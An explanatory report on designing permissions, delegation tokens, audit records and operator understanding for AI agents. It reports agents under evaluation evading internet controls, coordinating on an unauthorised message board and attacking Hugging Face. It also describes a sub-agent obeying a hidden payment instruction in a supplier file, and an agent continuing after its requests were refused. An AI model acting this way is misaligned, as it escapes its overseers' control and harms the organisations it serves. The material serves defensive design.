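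The classifier labels each tool rather than each use of it, so it would treat payments of €5 and €5,000 alike. A company with many unfamiliar tools may need a similar classifier to draft labels, but the invoice agent has only a few tools. Somebody can write a consequence statement for each one, with blanks for the amount and recipient, and test it before the clerk has to rely on it.

### From Android permissions to approval fatigue

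People ignored permission requests long before they supervised AI agents. Early Android phones listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user had to accept the whole list or do without the app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) investigated whether these lists warned people effectively, using a survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study. Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, reported in a presentation of the results that 17% of the laboratory participants looked at the permissions while installing an app. Another 42% did not know that permissions existed.

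Android later replaced the list with requests that appear when an app tries to access sensitive data, as *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021) recounts. A request for the user's location makes more sense when the user has just opened a map. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that such requests suit phones because an app uses only a few resources. An agent may need several pieces of data for a single task, so asking about each one can produce far more prompts.

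People who get many permission requests may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97%.

### What a high approval rate can hide

A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose the company lowers the invoice agent's limit to €500, which sends the clerk 12 more requests a day, or 240 over a month of 20 working days. If 2% of the payments are wrong, as in the earlier example, the clerk should refuse about five of the 240. A clerk who caught every wrong payment would approve 98% of the requests, and so would a clerk who refused five at random, but the second clerk would catch a wrong payment only about once in ten months.

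Fatigue is not the only reason people approve without looking, either. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described time pressure.

To tell careful approval from careless approval, researchers need requests they know are bad. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

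This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate. However, the testers had little to lose in a test environment. The decline during long sessions fits approval fatigue, but people who click quickly may reach their 50th prompt sooner, so fatigue may not explain all of it. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to support making automatic review the default.

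Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality, not its safety, but they suggest that people pay more attention when a request describes the work as a whole. In Yan's experiment, people who had to allow or deny every action refused 60% of the overreach. They had only 18 prompts to answer, all in plain language. The two experiments are too different to compare directly, but both give reason to prefer a few clear prompts to a long series of commands.

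### Replacing some prompts with automatic review

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, a large improvement over 13.6%. But fewer prompts do not guarantee better protection. In Yan's experiment, standing rules removed about 40% of the prompts, and more overreach went through.

An automatic reviewer can also misread what a person has approved. In an earlier Anthropic test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, if a user asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, the reviewer might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

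### Checking at intervals

An agent can stop at a few checkpoints and let the user review several steps together, instead of asking about each action. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise agents. When something went wrong, most of them read the agent's steps from the beginning to find the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the steps that followed. The researchers then built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected total time.

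A simplified calculation with illustrative figures shows the trade-off. Suppose the invoice agent prepares a monthly report in 30 steps. Each check takes the clerk 20 seconds, and each step has a 1% chance of an error. After an error, the agent must redo that step and every later step up to the check, at 40 seconds each.

| When the clerk checks | Time checking | Expected time redoing work | Total |
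|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 600 seconds | 12 seconds | 612 seconds |
| After every ten steps | 60 seconds | 64 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Only at the end | 20 seconds | 169 seconds | 189 seconds |

Zhou and colleagues tested their model with 48 people, who watched agents work and corrected the agents' mistakes. Intermediate checkpoints reduced the time to complete a task by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

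The experiment measured how quickly people repaired errors, so it does not show whether checkpoints help them refuse actions that exceed the agent's authority. It also relied on the assumption that the agent could redo the work. For a payment, the time saved matters less than whether the check comes before the money leaves.

### Predicting the user's answer

Software can also learn from a person's past decisions and answer some permission requests on their behalf. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people what data they would let an assistant share in various situations, then trained a system to predict each person's answers from their earlier ones and those of similar people.

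The system predicted 85.1% of the answers correctly, but it would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the user had refused. When it answered only the requests it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered only 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

People whose preferences varied were harder to predict. One participant generally shared data about travel and health but refused for finance and shopping, and the system predicted that person's choices correctly only 49% of the time. The test also used only answers of "always share" or "never share", so it left out requests that people wanted to consider case by case. In Yan's experiment, most people chose "ask". Because the study concerned sharing data, it is weak evidence of how well a system could predict the clerk's decisions on payments.

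### Comparing designs in Janus

Researchers tested these remedies on different tasks and with different measures, so the results do not show which remedy is best. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a test environment for comparing ways of involving the user under the same conditions. They tried six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user answering the requests.

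Researchers found that user input could significantly strengthen privacy and security, and that AI help could make the decisions less demanding. Designers also had to allow for realistic behaviour such as fatigue, and no design was best in every situation. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, but Yan notes that tests showed a rule suited to one case might not fit a later one.

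Simulated users let researchers discard weak designs with little effort before testing the others on people. But a simulated user tires only in the way its programmer chose, so Janus cannot show how a clerk will answer the last permission request of a busy day.

The company could combine several remedies to suit the invoice agent's different kinds of payment. The payment service could refuse any account added in the past week, and the automatic reviewer could handle small payments to familiar accounts. The clerk could review invoices over €2,000. If there were four of these a day, the clerk would answer four detailed prompts and have time to phone a supplier when something looked wrong.

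## Tracing delegated authority and recording its use

The clerk approves the larger payments. The invoice agent makes the others with authority from the finance manager, and it can pass authority on to its sub-agent. A delegation chain is the sequence of people and agents through which authority passes. Here, the chain runs from the finance manager to the invoice agent to the sub-agent, but the payment service records only the finance manager because both agents use the manager's token.

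### How a chain disappears from the records

A shared account hides the chain of delegation because every action appears under one name. If five agents log in as "accounts-bot", nobody can tell from the name which of them made a payment. A borrowed user token can be more misleading, because the name belongs to a real person. If an agent makes a wrong payment with the finance manager's token, an investigator might start by asking the manager why they made it.

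Long-lived keys make it hard to trace where an agent's authority came from. An employee may create a key for a trial, save it in a settings file and then leave the company, while the key keeps working. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), a survey of IT and security leaders, found that 31% of agent pilots had been abandoned, cancelled or paused indefinitely, and that many of these had left working credentials behind.

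Incident reports now include agents that work on an employee's behalf. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix. Of these chiefs, 95% reported that their company had had at least one insider incident over the previous 12 months with some link to AI agents or similar systems. That figure includes minor incidents, and employees and other trusted users accounted for 72% of incidents on average.

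In March, Delinea (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 IT decision-makers about "non-human identities", the accounts that programs and agents use. Of those surveyed, 80% could not always tell why such an account had performed a privileged action, and 59% lacked a workable alternative to standing access, which stays in place even when no task needs it. Cequence, Trellix and Delinea all sell security products, so they have an interest in finding these problems.

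### Reading a delegated token

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, a 2020 internet standard, define a way to keep the chain visible. A program presents one token to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, and receives another for a particular job. To start a supplier look-up, the invoice agent could send a token showing that it acts for the finance manager, together with one that identifies the sub-agent. The new token might contain this illustrative data:

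```
{
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "lookup-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "suppliers.read",
  "aud": "https://suppliers.company.example",
  "exp": 1796739300
}
```

| Field | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | The party on whose behalf the work happens | Finance manager |
| `act` (acting party) | The party doing the work, with earlier parties nested inside | Sub-agent, which received the task from the invoice agent |
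| `scope` | The operations the token allows | Read supplier files |
| `aud` (audience) | The service that should accept the token | Supplier-file service |
| `exp` (expiry) | When the token stops working, in seconds since the start of 1970 | 14:15 UTC on 8 December 2026 |

Delegation differs from impersonation in that the token identifies the acting party. The sub-agent keeps its own identity while it represents the manager. With impersonation, a service that receives the token cannot distinguish the sub-agent from the manager. If the invoice agent sends the manager's token without anything that identifies the sub-agent, the server cannot issue a delegated token. The new token may still have a narrow scope and a short life, but it will name only the manager.

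The nested names record history and do not restrict anything. Under the standard, a service deciding whether to allow an action must consider only the current acting party and the token's main fields. The supplier-file service therefore can't refuse the sub-agent on the grounds that the invoice agent is untrusted. Any limit on the sub-agent has to be in the token's main fields or in the service's own rules.

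Combining scopes and audiences in one token can give an agent more access than it needs. A program that requests two scopes for two services is asking for both scopes at both services. Suppose the invoice agent needs to read supplier files and edit the ledger. A single token with "read" and "edit" for both services would also let it edit the supplier files, if the supplier-file service recognises the "edit" scope. Using a separate token for each service, with only the scope needed there, would avoid this.

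An expiry time can be very short. In one of the standard's examples, a service receives a token that lasts 60 seconds, enough for a single request to another service.

The token contains no information about the clerk, the €2,000 limit or the invoice that prompted the look-up. A display should translate its contents into something like "Sub-agent can read supplier files until 14:15, for the finance manager".

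Services can also describe the same agent differently. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing standards provide the `act` field but no consistent way to use it across several common kinds of token, or to indicate what type of entity is acting. An investigator who sees only the name "invoice-agent" might not know whether it refers to an AI agent or an ordinary program. McGuinness proposes a common format, but the document is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard.

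### Narrowing authority for the supplier look-up

A sub-agent should receive no more authority than its parent has, and no more than its task needs. If P is the parent's authority, N is what the task needs and S is the sub-agent's authority, the rule is:

S ⊆ P ∩ N

Here is the rule applied to an illustrative look-up, in which the sub-agent has to confirm the name and address on an invoice:

| Operation | Invoice agent may do it | Look-up needs it | Sub-agent receives it |
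|---|---|---|---|
| Read supplier files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search a public company register | No | Yes | No |
| Read the accounts mailbox | Yes | No | No |
| Edit the ledger | Yes | No | No |
| Pay up to €2,000 per invoice | Yes | No | No |

The second row shows why needing access for a task is not enough to justify granting it. Searching the register would help, but the invoice agent cannot pass on a right it doesn't have. The sub-agent must either report that it could not check the register or get access from someone with the right to grant it.

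*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would require this narrowing whenever an agent passes on a task. It would also limit the kinds of data and operations available to an agent within a tool, for example by letting it read only certain rows. For the look-up, that could mean one supplier's record instead of the whole directory.

They also suggest "meta-permissions", which govern what an agent may grant to others. An agent might be good at paying invoices but bad at judging whether another agent is trustworthy. The invoice agent could also misjudge which permissions a look-up needs, particularly if it has just read a malicious letter. The company could avoid relying on the agent's judgement by fixing the permissions for look-ups in advance and having the authorisation server refuse any wider grant.

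The token standard recommends restricting a token's scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but it leaves much of the policy to each deployment. Tomašev and colleagues suggest another approach, based on existing token formats such as Macaroons, in which each party in the chain can add restrictions before passing a token on. The invoice agent could take a token for all supplier files and restrict it to one record. The sub-agent could restrict the token further but not remove the first restriction.

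A correctly narrowed token prevents the sub-agent from making a payment itself, but the sub-agent can still influence one. If it returns the wrong supplier's reference, the invoice agent may pay the wrong company. This path would appear in the permission graph.

### What the clerk sees if the sub-agent inherits the full token

Suppose a note in a supplier file contains a hidden instruction to pay €1,900 to another supplier, and the sub-agent follows it. The clerk's activity list would depend on which token the sub-agent has:

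```
SUB-AGENT USES THE FINANCE MANAGER'S TOKEN
14:06  Finance manager     Read supplier 4471            Done
14:07  Finance manager     Pay €1,900 to supplier 5120   Done

SUB-AGENT HAS ITS OWN NARROW TOKEN
14:06  Look-up sub-agent   Read supplier 4471            Done
14:07  Look-up sub-agent   Pay €1,900 to supplier 5120   REFUSED
       Acting for: finance manager, through invoice agent
       Reason: token allows reading supplier files only
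```

In the first list, the payment looks routine because it is within the limit and appears under the name of somebody entitled to make payments. The clerk can't tell whether the manager, the invoice agent or the sub-agent made it. In the second list, the payment is refused, which gives the clerk a reason to inspect the supplier file, since a look-up should never involve a payment.

Changing only the labels would help less. If the sub-agent had its own name but kept the right to pay, the clerk would see who had sent the €1,900, but probably only after the money had gone.

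### A record of authority in use

The authority record shows what the company has approved. To explain a particular payment, an investigator also needs to know which rules were in force when the agent made it.

Suppose that on the evening of 2 December an IT administrator mistypes the invoice agent's limit as €5,000. The next morning the agent pays €4,200 without asking, and at 11:00 the finance manager restores the €2,000 limit. A week later, the clerk finds this line in a log of actions:

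```
3 Dec 10:32   Finance manager   Paid €4,200 to Norden Print
```

The current limit is €2,000, so the clerk might conclude that the payment service had failed to enforce it, or that the manager had made the payment personally. A record of authority in use would rule out both explanations. Here is an illustrative entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Invoice agent, acting for the finance manager |
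| Permission in force | Pay up to €5,000 per invoice without approval |
| Rule version | 18, saved by the IT administrator on 2 December at 17:52 |
| Reviewer | None |
| Approval | None required under version 18 |
| Action | Pay €4,200 to Norden Print for one invoice |
| Result | Bank confirmed the payment on 3 December at 10:32 |

The clerk can now tell who allowed the payment. The administrator had saved version 18 of the rule, which allowed it, and nobody approved the payment individually. The authority record shows that the finance manager had approved a limit of only €2,000. The company can therefore investigate how an administrator could raise the limit without the manager's agreement, instead of looking for a fault in the agent.

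The payment service should write the entry when it makes its decision, because an entry reconstructed later from the settings page would contain the €2,000 limit and hide the mistake. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine recommends that a separate policy layer make and record such decisions without relying on the model's reasoning.

The same article recommends recording what an agent read before it acted, including messages from other agents. It cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation got around controls on their internet access and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those agents later took part in the attack. A list of one agent's actions would not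 show which of those messages had influenced it.

Such a record can become large and sensitive, because the inputs may include private email. In the Trellix survey, 46% of security chiefs named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring as a barrier to detecting insider incidents. The company could store a reference, rather than a second copy, for each letter the invoice agent reads, and restrict who may open it. An agent that only summarises public documents needs a much smaller record.

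Many organisations could not produce an entry like the one above. In September, Delinea (2026) reported that 99.7% of organisations in a survey of 2,254 IT and security leaders had a formal policy on what data AI may access. Only 36% of the leaders could always trace sensitive access to a named person who had authorised it. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 46% of organisations could not easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's activity over the past 30 days, a figure apparently from the Cequence survey.

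### Expiry and withdrawal along the chain

If the finance manager cancels the invoice agent's token at 14:08, the sub-agent's token may keep working until it expires at 14:15. The standard by Jones and colleagues treats a token exchange as a single event that does not closely tie the new token to the old one. Systems can pass on a cancellation, but the standard does not make this automatic. If the sub-agent's token lasted eight hours, the sub-agent could keep reading supplier files long after the manager thought its access had ended.

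Services can partly close this gap by notifying one another. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, an existing format for security signals that cooperating services can use to reduce access. The company would still have to check that the supplier-file service acts on these signals.

An auditor should also look for refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens. Limiting each access token to ten minutes offers little protection if the sub-agent can keep obtaining new ones. The exchange standard allows refresh tokens where work must continue after the original credential is no longer valid, for example when the user is absent.

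Tomašev and colleagues want the withdrawal of authority to take effect across the whole delegation chain at once. If monitoring software flagged suspicious behaviour by the invoice agent, the software would immediately invalidate the active tokens of every agent below that agent. For high-stakes work, they would grant access only when a task needs it and revoke it when the task ends.

They also propose stopping points in long chains, where people can no longer follow who is responsible for what. There, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person at the top for renewed authority. The first option seems hard to apply to software, since whoever runs the agent would presumably have to pay for its mistakes. The second is easier to picture. If the look-up sub-agent were about to hand its work to an outside company's agent, it would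 stop until the finance manager agreed.

### Renewing authority after something changes

An agent's authority can lose its justification while every token is still valid. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a way to handle this:

1. Record the evidence that justified the agent's authority and the conditions under which that evidence applies.
2. When something changes, check which evidence still applies.
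3. Work out what the remaining evidence supports, and use the organisation's policy to set the agent's current limits. These can never exceed the maximum that a person has granted.
4. If the limits change, increase a version number called the "authority epoch". Reject any action that the system authorised under an earlier epoch, unless it passes a complete new check.

In the paper's example, a trading agent's order is authorised under epoch 41 and waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. A further check lets the software reject the order, which the queue would otherwise send even though the agent no longer has authority to place it.

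The second step depends on a distinction between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies. If the company tested the invoice agent on fake invoices in November and replaced its model in December, the November results are still accurate. They just describe a different model. These are illustrative responses to several kinds of change:

| What changes | Why the earlier tests may not apply | Possible response |
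|---|---|---|
| Model: the company installs a new version | The tests used the old version | The clerk approves every payment until the new version passes |
| Tools: the sub-agent gains web search | The tests covered only the company's own files | Block web search until somebody has tested it with malicious pages |
| Memory: the agent saves a note that a supplier "needs no checks" | Nobody tested it with this note | Remove the note unless the finance manager confirms it |
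| Circumstances: criminals start sending more convincing fake invoices | The tests used cruder ones | Lower the limit to €500 until new tests are complete |

Many changes need no response. A faster server, for example, would not alter what the agent may do unless the policy or the evidence depended on server speed. The limits can go back up after new tests, but not above what the finance manager originally granted.

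The paper adds an optional second version number for the facts behind an individual approval, such as a supplier's account number, because those facts can change while the agent's general limits stay the same.

These ideas are at different stages of development:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Exchanging tokens with a subject, acting party, scope, audience and expiry | Published standard; each deployment decides how much of it to use |
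| A common description of agents as acting parties | Individual draft |
| Narrowing at each step, withdrawal along the chain and stopping points for liability | Combined framework proposed by Tomašev and colleagues, who did not build it |
| Renewing authority when evidence stops applying | Prototype, tested in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker |

Some parts of the DeepMind proposal exist separately. For instance, the paper on continuous authorisation describes CapScope, which sets the maximum permissions for a whole task, gives individual agents narrower permissions and checks each tool call against them.

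The prototype's tests showed that, in one simulated trading setting, the software followed its rules for reducing and restoring authority, ignoring irrelevant changes and rejecting outdated actions. They don't show that it would prevent harm in an accounts department, and the paper does not claim that it would. The software rejected outdated orders at a local gateway, so the tests did not establish whether an order could become outdated after passing the gateway and still take effect. The method also works only if a person or system notices the change. If a vendor replaced the invoice agent's model without telling anyone and nothing detected it, the epoch would stay the same.

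### Does visibility give false comfort?

In an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 84% said they could see how AI systems accessed their data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. Illumio, a security company that sells software for restricting connections between systems, appears to have sponsored the survey, and one of its executives supplied the commentary on the results.

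Both answers can be true, because seeing which systems an agent uses is easier than auditing everything it does in them. The gap of 35 percentage points therefore doesn't measure how many people were mistaken. An organisation that can see only which systems its agents use might know that the invoice agent used the payment service on 3 December but be unable to explain the €4,200 payment.

Other surveys give clearer signs of misplaced confidence. In Cequence's survey, 94% of leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% limited agents to the least access necessary. At least 61% must have been confident without applying that limit. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 68% of respondents were highly confident in their visibility into agents, while 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. This result is more ambiguous because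 finding those agents might have made an organisation confident.

An article in The Hacker News that promotes the vendor Token Security argues that visibility without enforcement creates "a dangerous kind of confidence". An organisation that lists all its agents may feel in control, but the list does not restrict what they do. The objection is sound but limited. A company could lose money even if every entry in the record of use were correct, and in the Cequence survey 55% of organisations needed hours and manual work to respond to an agent that had exceeded its scope. In a few hours, the invoice agent could use up its daily allowance of €30,000.

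Enforcement can also give false comfort. On the morning of 3 December, the payment service correctly enforced the wrong limit, and the finance manager could correct it only after seeing that it had changed. A strict token with the same €5,000 limit would not have helped. People must be able to see the rules to judge whether they are right, but still need software to enforce them when nobody is watching.

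The company should put enforcement first where a mistake is hard to reverse. Before spending money on a detailed feed of the sub-agent's activity, it should give the sub-agent a token that does not authorize payments.

Organisations often put off defining what an agent may do. In the October survey, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. About a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, making it the least common choice. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio suggests that organisations delay restricting a useful agent until they understand it better, and then never do. He recommends starting with one agent that can reach especially important data, writing down the three or four things it needs to do, and blocking everything else.

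The article in Infosecurity Magazine suggests a similarly small test for records, which is to choose one consequential action an agent took last week and try to explain it using only existing records. For the invoice agent, the clerk could pick a €1,900 payment and try to establish whether the manager, the agent or the sub-agent made it. If all three use the manager's token, the clerk will probably find only the manager's name.

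## Testing whether operators understand the agent's authority

The clerk can have an accurate display and complete records and still be wrong about what the agent may do. Somebody can test the clerk's understanding by describing an action and asking whether, if the agent attempted it, the software would allow it, hold it for the clerk's approval, or refuse it.

The question has to include "if the agent attempted it" because it is possible to predict how the software would respond to an attempt, but not whether the model would make one. The six example questions below assume that the current mode is "Agent pays alone up to €2,000" and that the sub-agent has its own token, which only lets it read supplier files.

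| The agent tries to... | Right answer | False belief the question can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a €1,900 invoice | Goes ahead | The limit is lower than €2,000 |
| Pay €900 to a supplier that is not on the approved list | Goes ahead | The payment service enforces the list |
| Pay another €600 on an invoice after paying €1,800 | Waits for the clerk | The limit applies to each payment separately |
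| Pay €800 after paying €29,500 the same day | Waits for the clerk | Only the limit per invoice matters |
| Enter a supplier's new account number | Refused | The agent can still edit bank details |
| Have its sub-agent pay €50 | Refused | The sub-agent can do whatever the agent can |

The test writer should find the right answers by submitting these requests to a test copy of the system. If the answers came from the clerk's guide, a clerk who knew how the system actually responds could be marked wrong because of a mistake in the guide.

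### When to ask and what to measure

A clerk who has just read the guide may answer well but forget the rules by the following week, so the questions should come up during realistic work. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes a study that did this with a simulated military robot. When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused and participants answered questions about the robot's status, its reasons and what would happen next. The clerk could similarly work through test invoices in a simulated shift that pauses for questions.

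Mumaw and Billman describe a variation for pilots, in which the evaluator briefly hides the display and asks for a current value. The clerk's answers depend on memory when the screen is hidden, and on whether the clerk can find and interpret the information when it is visible. A clerk who answers correctly only when the screen is visible may just need a reminder to look at it. Asking all the questions at the end of the shift avoids interruptions, but by then the clerk may have forgotten something they knew at the time.

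The tester should ask some questions after the mode changes. For example, the tester can ask the same question about a €1,900 invoice before and after switching from "You approve each payment" to "Agent pays alone up to €2,000". The right answer is different in each mode, so a clerk who gives the same answer twice has missed the switch or misunderstood a label. The tester should also ask some questions after a break, because the mode can change while the clerk is away.

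Questions also make people more watchful than usual, so the tester should make at least one change without asking about it and see whether the clerk responds. Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right action may be the best evidence of awareness, because someone who acts correctly has probably noticed the change and understood it. If the clerk does nothing, questions can help establish why. The clerk may have seen the change but not known what it meant, like the pilots who looked at a mode label without grasping it.

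| Measure | How to take it | What could make the result misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare each prediction with what the software does | Most questions have the same right answer, so a person can score well by guessing it |
| Confidence | Ask how sure the operator is of each answer | An average hides answers that are confident and wrong |
| Time to notice a change | Start timing when the mode changes and stop when the operator mentions it or acts on it | The average leaves out people who never notice |
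| Success in stopping the agent | Ask the operator to stop all payments, then submit a test payment | The tester counts a click on the button as a success |

Confidence matters because people look things up when they are unsure. If the clerk is wrongly certain that the limit is €500, they have no reason to open a help page that gives the right figure.

### An illustrative test with 12 operators

Suppose the agent's vendor tests 12 operators who supervise copies of the invoice agent under identical rules. Each answers ten questions, for a total of 120 answers. The figures are illustrative.

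| What would happen | Answered "goes ahead" | Answered "waits for me" | Answered "refused" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead (5 questions) | 49 | 9 | 2 | 60 |
| Waits for the operator (3 questions) | 2 | 31 | 3 | 36 |
| Refused (2 questions) | 1 | 1 | 22 | 24 |

The operators gave 102 right answers out of 120 (85%). In 14 of the 18 errors, the operator underestimated the agent's authority, expecting a tighter restriction than the software imposes.

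Operators who overestimate the agent's authority may waste time checking for payments it could not have made, or leave an urgent invoice for it to pay. They are likely to discover the mistake when an approval prompt or a refusal appears. Underestimates can go unnoticed for much longer. In 11 of the 14 cases, including that of the clerk who thought the agent had a €500 limit, the operator expected a payment to stop when it would have gone out without approval, and nothing on the screen would have shown the mistake. In the other three, the operator expected a refusal but would have received a prompt, which would have revealed the mistake.

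The vendor should therefore look closely at those 11 errors. They came from 60 answers, an error rate of 18% that is not apparent from the overall accuracy of 85%. The vendor should also keep counting overestimates, because telling operators to assume that the agent can do anything would eliminate underestimates but leave operators not knowing which payments to check.

The 120 answers are also weaker evidence than 120 answers from different people. One operator who thinks the limit is €500 will get every question about payments between €500 and €2,000 wrong, so a single false belief can produce several errors. A standard correction estimates how many independent answers would be equally informative:

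effective number of answers = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of answers, m is the number from each person, and ρ measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 for no more alike than answers from different people to 1 for complete agreement. If ρ is 0.3, the vendor has the equivalent of

120 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 32 answers

If all 120 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy would run from about 79% to 91%. With the correction, it runs from about 73% to 97%.

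Errors can cluster by question as well as by operator. If most of the 14 underestimates came from three operators, the vendor could explain the rules to those three again. If nine came from the question about the supplier not on the approved list, the display probably makes an instruction look like an enforced limit, and the vendor should change it. A retest needs new questions because people may remember the old answers.

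Even if all 12 operators answered a question correctly, the true error rate among similar operators could be about one in five, because the sample is so small. For a question about an irreversible action, the vendor might want to test more people or add an enforced limit that makes a wrong belief less harmful.

### What people say about their own understanding

A survey would be easier to run than a test. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Larissa Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same patterns appeared more widely. Of the survey respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood agent behaviour, 24.3% said they partly understood it and 0.9% said they didn't understand it at all. However, 62.6% had doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed.

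Given those figures, at least 41 of the 115 people, more than a third, must have both claimed full understanding and doubted an agent's claims. The two answers can be consistent, because someone who knows an agent well may have learned not to take its word. But "full understanding" could also mean several things. One interviewee understood the agent's output and whatever else was observable, but not what happened "under the hood". In a survey, that person might reasonably have chosen either "full" or "partial". Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent, but that share is not directly comparable with the survey percentages because the two groups answered in different ways.

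Of the 107 respondents who were asked about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. When asked more generally, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. At least 22% therefore said they paid close attention but did not say they read the requests carefully.

None of these figures measures whether people were right about what an agent could do. People may misremember their habits or describe them too favorably, which is why Salerno and colleagues think the 33.6% is probably too low. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts, online communities and social media, so people with strong views about agents may be overrepresented. Self-reported control is no better a measure, because even the group that blocked the least overreach in Yan's experiment reported high control.

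Self-reports are much better at showing why people behave as they do. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some work and not reading anything the agent produced. A comprehension test without time pressure would miss that problem, so part of the test should have a realistic deadline.

Interviews can also suggest what to test. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace, asked it to change one project, and found that it had changed others too. Another said it was impossible to see what sub-agents were doing. A third refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A question for the clerk based on this last case might be "You refuse an invoice, and the agent submits it again under another number. What happens?"

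### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

If a test reveals false beliefs, the obvious remedy is to show operators more. Researchers have studied this mainly under the name of agent transparency, which means making an automated system's workings visible to the person supervising it. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out an influential model for the US Army Research Laboratory. It draws on an older theory in which people who are aware of a situation perceive what is there, understand what it means and project what will happen next. The model lists information that an agent's display can provide for each:

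| Level | Information | Illustrative display for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing: its state, goals and plans | "Preparing to pay €1,450 to Norden Print" |
| 2 | Why: its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "The invoice matches the order and is due tomorrow" |
| 3 | What it expects: likely outcomes and uncertainty | "Payment should arrive on Thursday; this may be a duplicate invoice" |

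A display can include all three levels and still leave out the agent's authority. The clerk in this example would know why the agent plans to pay Norden Print but not whether the payment will wait for approval. An earlier model by Lyons comes closer to covering authority because, according to Bhaskara, it calls for a shared understanding of who is responsible for each task and how much autonomy the system currently has. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) later extended the three-level model to include how people and agents divide work, but the main experiments tested the original levels.

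The best-known experiments belong to IMPACT, a project of the US Department of Defense to help one person direct many uncrewed vehicles. Mercado and colleagues ran the first, *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. College students received missions to defend a base, and for each one an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Plan A was sometimes the wrong choice, and the students had to judge this from the vehicles' capabilities, the surroundings and incoming messages. Each student worked with all three versions of the display. These are the results as Bhaskara gives them, with the first row calculated from the reported gains:

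| Information shown | Accepted the agent's plan when it was right | Rejected the agent's plan when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Reasons helped with both kinds of decision. Adding uncertainty helped students catch the agent's mistakes but made little difference when the agent was right. The students took no longer to decide and did not report a higher workload.

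Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a modified display that separated expected outcomes from uncertainty. Participants again performed best with the most information, and their workload did not rise, but they took longer to decide. Bhaskara notes that a 2016 report of the results left out the statistics needed to tell whether each addition of information made a reliable difference.

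The robot study with pauses for questions was part of another military project. For that study, Selkowitz and colleagues simulated a small robot carrying supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants used four displays in turn to keep track of the robot while watching for threats. When a display added expected outcomes to the robot's status and reasons, participants gave better answers about why it was acting and what would happen next. Adding uncertainty did not improve their answers further. Answers about the robot's current status did not differ between displays, perhaps because even the simplest one showed it.

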